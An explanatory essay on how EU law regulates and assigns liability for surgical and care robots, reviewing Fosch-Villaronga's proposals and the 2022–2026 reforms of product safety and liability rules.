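The 2022 paper criticises EU law for having no separate class for surgical robots and so regulating them in the same way as "scalpels and screws". It describes them as class IIb devices under the old Medical Devices Directive and refers to a new regulation that "will come into effect in 2021". That regulation, the Medical Device Regulation, had applied for almost a year when the paper came out in April 2022.

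The regulation has no special class for surgical robots either, but its classes (I, IIa, IIb and III) represent degrees of risk rather than kinds of device. A reusable scalpel is in class I. A robot in class IIb needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks the manufacturer's evidence. Some bone screws are in the same class as the robot because the law treats the two as similarly risky, but their makers don't necessarily have to prove the same things. An international safety standard specifically for surgical robots, which the authors themselves cite, was published in 2019.

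A better criticism would be that a robot's class does not generally depend on its level of autonomy. A partial exception is that the regulation puts treatment devices, such as automated defibrillators, in class III if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how the device treats the patient. A robot that examined tissue and then decided where to cut might also fall into class III, though the rule was not written for surgery.

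Fosch-Villaronga and his co-authors are right that the EU has no training standard or licence for robotic surgeons, but the Medical Device Regulation is the wrong place to look for one, because it governs products and expressly leaves member states free to decide which health professionals may use certain devices. It requires the manufacturer's instructions to state any special training that users need. A court can use that statement to assess a surgeon's complaint of bad training, but the manufacturer decides what training to specify.

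In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the regulation, mainly to make certification cheaper and quicker. Certificates would no longer expire automatically after a maximum of five years. Medical devices would also move to a part of the EU's AI Act where most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly. Neither change would give surgical robots their own class or create a licence for surgeons. In July 2026 Keenan and colleagues still called standards for surgeons' credentials an urgent legislative priority.

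### Training and impact assessment

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues propose four remedies, starting with a common minimum of training. Surgeons would practise on simulators and then on real tissue, to learn how it reacts to the instruments. A compulsory module would cover positioning the patient, moving the robot into place and choosing where the instruments enter the body. Surgeons using more autonomous robots would learn to supervise them as they would a trainee. If a patient were harmed, it would be easier to hold an unqualified surgeon liable, along with the hospital that employed them.

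The list does not expressly include taking over from a stalled robot, although the paper describes that danger just before it. A single qualification might also be too crude, because the practice needed seems to vary by procedure. Keenan and colleagues cite estimates of 150 to 250 operations to become proficient in robotic prostate surgery, and about 91 to master a robotic hysterectomy.

The Robot Impact Assessment, or ROBIA, would come before the robot is used on patients. It has six steps:

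1. Establish the context, including who takes part in the operation and whether they have the right training.
2. Describe the robot, its tasks and its level of autonomy.
3. Identify the laws that apply to it.
4. Identify the risks, with their likelihood and severity and the chance of detecting a failure in time.
5. Decide how to avoid each risk, who must do it, and which risks will remain.
6. Monitor the results and consult the people involved.

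For the misplaced patient, the fourth step would be to record that the robot cannot detect when someone is lying in the wrong position. The fifth might be to require a named nurse to check the position before the robot moves. Manufacturers must already manage risks under the Medical Device Regulation, so the main benefit would be to take into account the particular hospital, with its own staff and rooms.

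A written assessment would also matter in court. A manufacturer that had listed a danger could hardly argue later that nobody could have discovered it, and a hospital that had promised a check would have to explain why nobody did it. Both therefore have a reason to write vague assessments. Fosch-Villaronga and his co-authors suggest that standards bodies or a dominant firm in the market could develop the procedure. Leaving it to the dominant firm seems unwise, since that firm would be designing the document that others might use against it.

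They also expect the assessment to reduce hospitals' liability, because patients would know the risks before they agree to surgery. That could help a hospital defend against a claim that nobody warned the patient. It would not excuse a careless operation, because patients who accept the risks of surgery do not consent to negligence.

### What Robo-terms could change

Robo-terms are the most original of the remedies. Fosch-Villaronga modelled them on the Incoterms, standard terms for international sales published by the International Chamber of Commerce. Under a "free on board" contract, for example, the seller bears the risk of losing the goods until they are on the ship, and the buyer bears it afterwards. Robo-terms would likewise define who is responsible at each stage of a robot's use, if the parties accept them. The manufacturer might take responsibility for the software and initial training,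 and the hospital for positioning the patient and checking the settings. Fosch-Villaronga and his co-authors acknowledge that the idea needs more work.

The main limit of Robo-terms is that the patient is not a party to the contract, and under EU law no contract can take away the patient's claim against the manufacturer. For example, a court might order the manufacturer to pay the wrongly positioned patient 400,000 euros because the robot should have detected the error. If the Robo-terms make the hospital responsible for positioning, the manufacturer may be able to recover some or all of that money from the hospital, but the patient can still claim the full amount from the manufacturer.

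Robo-terms could still have a few modest benefits beyond dividing the cost. A hospital that has accepted a contractual duty to check every patient's position will find it hard to deny that duty, which would help a patient who sues for carelessness and manages to obtain the contract. Clear duties might also prevent accidents, since people are more likely to do a check if they know it is their job. And insurers could set each party's premium with more confidence.

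An important weakness in the comparison with shipping is that goods pass from seller to buyer at an identifiable moment, while a surgeon and a robot often act together. In both mirror cases the error happens at one stage and the injury at another, so a rule that assigns responsibility by stage has to specify which stage counts. The terms would also have to bind the network company in the cloud example, which may have no contract with the robot's manufacturer. A dominant manufacturer could write terms that pass most of the cost to hospitals.

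Patients might benefit more from a system that does not require them to identify the responsible party. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja examined what a Danish patient could do after an unknown attacker's cyberattack on a surgical robot. The patient can sue or use a public compensation scheme, in which the manufacturer is not a party. They concluded that Danish law can compensate such patients efficiently, partly because compensation depends on the injury, whether it resulted from an ordinary safety failure or an attack. Robo-terms could then help the institutions divide the cost among themselves.

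### Reporting near misses

The last remedy is a standard system for reporting accidents and "near misses", in which a patient could have been harmed but was not. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues think surgeons and hospitals often fail to report such events because reporting is tedious and might expose them to liability. A good collection of reports would help courts tell device failure from malpractice and help manufacturers and hospitals see what to improve.

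They are too critical of the American database when they call reporting to it voluntary. Alemzadeh and colleagues explain that reporting is mandatory for manufacturers, distributors and hospitals, and voluntary only for individual doctors and patients. The database also contains many near misses, since 8,061 of the 10,624 reports described malfunctions rather than injuries or deaths.

Even so, malfunctions are underreported. The database records them in about 0.46% of robotic operations, whereas studies by individual hospitals found an average of 3%. Perhaps five out of six malfunctions therefore never reached the database, though the hospitals may have counted smaller faults.

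European law also goes further than the 2022 paper suggests. Under the Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers must report malfunctions that might have led to death or serious harm, even if nobody was hurt. But manufacturers can report only what they hear about, and the regulation only requires member states to encourage health professionals to report. The unreported near misses are therefore probably those that only the surgical team saw, such as when a nurse noticed in time that the patient was in the wrong position.

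## The European Union's reform of safety and liability rules

In September 2022, five months after the surgery paper came out, the European Commission proposed two directives on liability. One became the Revised Product Liability Directive, which updates the 1985 rules for the digital age (De Luca, *Revised Product Liability Directive*, 2023). It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The other, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people sue over carelessness with an AI system, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. The works consulted, including posts by Fosch-Villaronga's research project, ERC StG "Safe and Sound" (2025), contain no statement by him on either proposal.

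His most direct comments on EU liability law from these years are in an earlier paper, *The Progressive Intertwinement Between Design, Human Needs and the Regulation of Care* (2019). In it, Fosch-Villaronga and Özcan worried about the development-risk defence because it is unclear what counts as available knowledge. Their example was an exoskeleton that helps someone walk. Researchers had already published algorithms that help such a device keep its balance after a push, but nothing obliged manufacturers to include them.

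The defence would probably not protect a manufacturer who left out the balancing software. It applies only if nobody could have discovered the defect, and everyone knows that a person in an exoskeleton can fall when pushed. It is harder to say whether users are entitled to expect the software, and so whether a device without it is defective at all.

Fosch-Villaronga and Özcan also discussed injuries that appear only after long use. A wearer with no feeling in their legs may not notice that the robot is straining a muscle, and so cannot warn the therapist. The philosopher Edoardo Datteri uses the term "prospective liability" for the question of whether using such a robot on people is acceptable while its risks are unknown. Fosch-Villaronga and Özcan wanted precautions, such as sensors that report how the wearer's joints are moving.

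### Bodies the safety standard leaves out

Fosch-Villaronga was more directly involved in the reform of product safety law. In 2020 he served on a Commission sub-group on AI and connected products that helped revise the General Product Safety Directive, according to the author's note in his *On Healthcare Robots* (2021). EU Monitor's *Consumer Safety Network (CSN)* lists him as an expert appointed in a personal capacity. The sub-group had until May 2020 to assess how well existing safety rules suited AI, software and connected products, according to BEAMA's *Consumer Safety Network (CSN) AI and connected products safety subgroup* (2019). His membership does not show which of the group's views he shared.

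Fosch-Villaronga's publications repeatedly criticise safety rules for focusing on physical injury. In *An iterative regulatory process for robot governance*, Drukarch, Calleja and Fosch-Villaronga report that robot developers themselves raised psychological harm as a risk the rules should cover.

Psychological and physical safety are hard to separate for someone wearing an exoskeleton. Someone who has used a wheelchair for years may fear falling, and fear changes how a person walks, which can make a fall more likely. ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, does not list this fear as a hazard. It also treats collisions with walls and other obstacles as irrelevant to exoskeletons, although people wear them around the house. These omissions matter because EU law presumes that a manufacturer who follows the standard meets the safety requirements it covers.

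In *Accounting for Diversity in Robot Design, Testbeds, and Safety Standardization*, Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2023) report testing a research exoskeleton, the Exo-H3, for two weeks at a hospital in Madrid. In the first week, a woman who had said she was not afraid of falling changed her mind after walking in it. Her measured stress soon reached the top of the scale, and the device hurt her hips even at its widest setting. A taller and heavier man had neither problem. An older man with one paralysed leg, the kind of person who might benefit most, could stand in the exoskeleton but not walk.

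Sixteen volunteers came for the second week, but three could not wear the Exo-H3, which its manufacturer describes as able to adapt to different sizes. One man was too broad for it, and a small woman would have slipped through it. It would not close on the third, who had a short trunk and large breasts.

Comparing one woman with one man is weak evidence about women in general, and the Exo-H3 is only one model. The problems with fit are better evidence, since three failures among sixteen people show that an adjustable device may still exclude people with ordinary bodies. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch want the standard to require designs that suit different bodies, and manufacturers to list who can safely use each robot. They also object to a project that planned to offer walking on slippery ground only in its "deluxe" exoskeleton, because a user cannot always avoid a wet floor.

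The law behind the standard is broader than they suggest. The EU's 2006 Machinery Directive requires manufacturers to reduce psychological stress and to allow for differences in users' size and strength. The gap is mostly in the detailed guidance that engineers follow.

The General Product Safety Regulation, which replaced the old directive in December 2024, goes further. Anyone assessing a consumer product under it must consider the risks to children, older people and people with disabilities, how gender differences affect safety, and whether the product can learn. This is close to what Fosch-Villaronga had been asking for, but the duty is general and doesn't specify design details such as the width of a hip frame.

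### Rules based on tests

That level of detail requires data. In *Harnessing robot experimentation to optimize the regulatory framing of emerging robot technologies*, Calleja, Drukarch and Fosch-Villaronga (2022) argue that regulators know far less about robots than the companies that build them. They want robot regulators to have systematic evidence similar to what food and medicine regulators rely on. They propose collecting it in testing zones, where researchers can expose different people to the same hazard under the same conditions.

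For example, ISO 13482 gives little guidance on when a robot should make a protective stop. Stopping is usually safe for a vacuum cleaner, but an exoskeleton that stops halfway up a staircase may make its wearer fall. In Madrid, the researchers triggered the stop at unpredictable moments during exercises that included standing up, sitting down and walking on slopes. Six volunteers said afterwards that they had felt no risk of falling, and four were unsure. Larger tests could show which movements a stop must never interrupt.

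*Science for Robot Policy* (Fosch-Villaronga, Shaffique and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into a general procedure. Researchers start with the law that applies to a robot and look for risks it misses. They test those risks in simulators, then in testing zones, people's everyday surroundings and finally the market. They then analyse the results and explain them to lawmakers. In the paper's invented example, 30% of a robot's malfunctions happen in confined spaces. Researchers trace these to badly calibrated sensors, which gives a standards committee something specific to regulate.

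Calleja and colleagues acknowledge that tests in testing zones can miss risks. Many exoskeleton studies concluded that there was no risk of falling because nobody fell, but an overhead harness may have been holding the volunteers up. A test can also miss what happens after months of use. For example, the cleaning robot took about six months in one home to learn to clean a dark hallway.

Accident reports from the market could fill this gap, but *Science for Robot Policy*, which Fosch-Villaronga co-wrote, predicts that companies will underreport accidents because they fear liability and reporting is not mandatory. The second reason is partly out of date for consumer products. The General Product Safety Regulation requires manufacturers to report accidents that cause death or serious harm to health, though reporting near misses remains largely voluntary.

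The evidence for the procedure is thin so far. It comes from two earlier projects by Fosch-Villaronga's own group, LIAISON and PROPELLING, the second of which ran the exoskeleton tests. These projects show that researchers can find gaps in a standard, but getting the gaps closed is harder. Drukarch and colleagues note that a 2020 revision of ISO 13482 still had no specific provisions for children, older people or pregnant women.

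### What the revised directive changes

The woman who tripped over the learning vacuum cleaner faced difficulties under the 1985 directive because one of the companies involved supplied a service, the robot had changed since its sale, and the companies held the evidence. She would be in a much better position if the robot went on sale in 2027.

Software, including AI systems, now counts as a product, according to EUbusiness's questions and answers on the reform. A digital service counts as a component if the robot cannot perform one of its functions without it. So if the manufacturer built another company's map-processing service into the robot vacuum cleaner, and that service made the robot defective, the woman can claim the whole sum from either the manufacturer or the other company.

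This deals with much of what troubled Fosch-Villaronga and Millard about cloud robotics. In *Exploring fairness in service robotics*, Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues (2025) still say that cloud services split responsibility among several firms, but insist that manufacturers should be "fully accountable for the robots they develop". The directive comes close to this. It does not treat an ordinary internet connection as a component, but a robot that becomes dangerous when it loses its connection can be defective. That should help the patient whose surgeon saw the camera picture half a second late.

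Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could argue that a robot had learned its dangerous behaviour after leaving the factory. The reform removes this later-defect defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was within the manufacturer's control. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety.

The reform keeps the development-risk defence, along with the uncertainty that Fosch-Villaronga and Özcan complained about. But the defence no longer depends only on what was known on the day of sale. If the manufacturer keeps control of the robot through updates, it has to keep up with later scientific discoveries.

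The biggest change for victims concerns evidence. The woman must first present enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as her medical records and the family's account of the robot cleaning in the dark. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. The court presumes that the robot was defective if the manufacturer refuses, if the robot obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or if it failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.

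Even if the manufacturer cooperates, its records may be too complicated for the claimant's expert to interpret. The court must then presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that she faces excessive difficulty in proving them and shows that they are likely. The manufacturer may still prove otherwise. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), researchers at the Commission's research centre, had examined cases involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, and had concluded that the law should ease the burden of proof on victims.

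The new rules address Fosch-Villaronga's complaint that claimants need information about the incident and the whole system. But a court cannot order anyone to disclose a record that never existed. If the robot did not log why it started cleaning at night, the woman has to rely on the presumptions. The black box he recommended in his thesis would therefore still be useful.

Several smaller changes match his work on exoskeletons:

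- **Psychological harm.** Personal injury now expressly includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. An anxiety disorder that a doctor diagnoses after a fall could qualify, but being afraid of the device would not.
- **Different bodies.** A court must consider the specific needs of the people for whom the product is intended. A company that sells exoskeletons to women could not excuse a hip injury by pointing out that the frame fits most men.
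- **Slow injuries.** A victim whose injury takes years to appear may have up to 25 years to sue, instead of ten. This would help the wearer who cannot feel a strained muscle.

Lexology's *Product liability for psychological harm* (2026) predicts that claims for psychological distress will become easier to win in both the EU and the United States. In the EU, many will still fail because claimants need a medically recognised condition. The directive also does not compensate people for discrimination alone. The three volunteers who could not wear the exoskeleton had good reason to complain about its design but suffered no damage for which they could claim.

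Weak safety rules can also make a liability claim harder. One of the presumptions of defect applies only if the claimant shows that the robot did not meet a mandatory requirement, and a breach of a precise rule is easier to prove than a breach of a vague duty to consider psychological stress. Fosch-Villaronga's work on standards may therefore help victims in court, even though he wrote most of it to prevent harm.

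The reform will take years to reach many patients, because products placed on the market before the starting date remain under the 1985 directive. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) nevertheless warns companies that put AI into robots and medical devices to prepare for greater liability. In *New product liability in the Age of AI*, de Boiscuille calls the reform an updated version of an old regime that is still limited in its ability to compensate victims. That description seems fair, but the new rules on evidence are a large improvement for someone suing a robot manufacturer.

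### The proposal that the Commission withdrew

The revised directive covers claims against manufacturers and others who supply products. It does not help a patient who wants to sue a hospital for using a good product carelessly. The AI Liability Directive was meant to cover such claims, under national rules on fault.

Suppose a clinic uses an exoskeleton with an AI system that plans each step. Contrary to the instructions, the staff load another patient's data, and the exoskeleton takes a long stride that breaks the wearer's leg. The patient can prove the staff's mistake and the injury, but perhaps not that the wrong data caused the long stride. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* calls the proposed solution a rebuttable "presumption of causality". The court would have presumed that the mistake caused the long stride unless the clinic disproved it. Courts could also have ordered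 disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems.

The patient would still have had to prove that someone was at fault. The proposal was also not meant to cover cases in which an AI system only advised a human who then made the decision. That would have excluded much medical AI, such as a program that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement on it. Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability* describes the withdrawal as part of a wider shift from liability reform towards rules that companies must follow in advance. Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, opposed the decision.

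Opponents of the proposed directive had a reasonable case. The revised Product Liability Directive already covers many of the same accidents, and companies also have to comply with the AI Act. Since the proposal left each country's basic law on fault in place, businesses would still have faced 27 different systems.

But rules that companies must follow in advance do not compensate people who are harmed. Without the AI Liability Directive, a patient suing a hospital depends on national law for help with evidence, and that help varies by country. The directive's absence matters more for harms that product liability does not cover, such as discrimination by an AI system. On balance the proposal was worth keeping, though it would have solved less than its name suggested because it still required fault.

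### When no one was at fault

The hardest remaining case is a medical AI system that harms a patient even though everyone involved was careful. For example, a system that sets drug doses by itself might make fewer mistakes than doctors but still give one patient a dangerous dose, and nobody can explain why. This could happen even if the manufacturer tested the system properly and the hospital followed the instructions.

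The patient could sue the manufacturer under the revised directive and ask the court to presume a defect. It is uncertain, though, whether one bad dose makes a system defective if it is safer than the doctors it replaces, because people may not be entitled to expect a machine that never makes a mistake. Even if the court found a defect, the manufacturer might succeed with the development-risk defence. The withdrawn directive would not have helped the patient, because there was no fault to which its presumption could apply.

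In *Exploring fairness in service robotics*, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues write that those who make, develop or deploy a robot must answer for its decisions, and that transparency helps users challenge those decisions. That might get the patient an explanation, but an explanation that everyone acted properly would not entitle them to compensation.

Legislators could close this gap without making the machine a legal person. In 2020 the European Parliament recommended strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, so the hospital would pay whether or not it had been careless. The Commission chose the fault-based proposal instead. A public compensation scheme like Denmark's would be another way to pay the patient.
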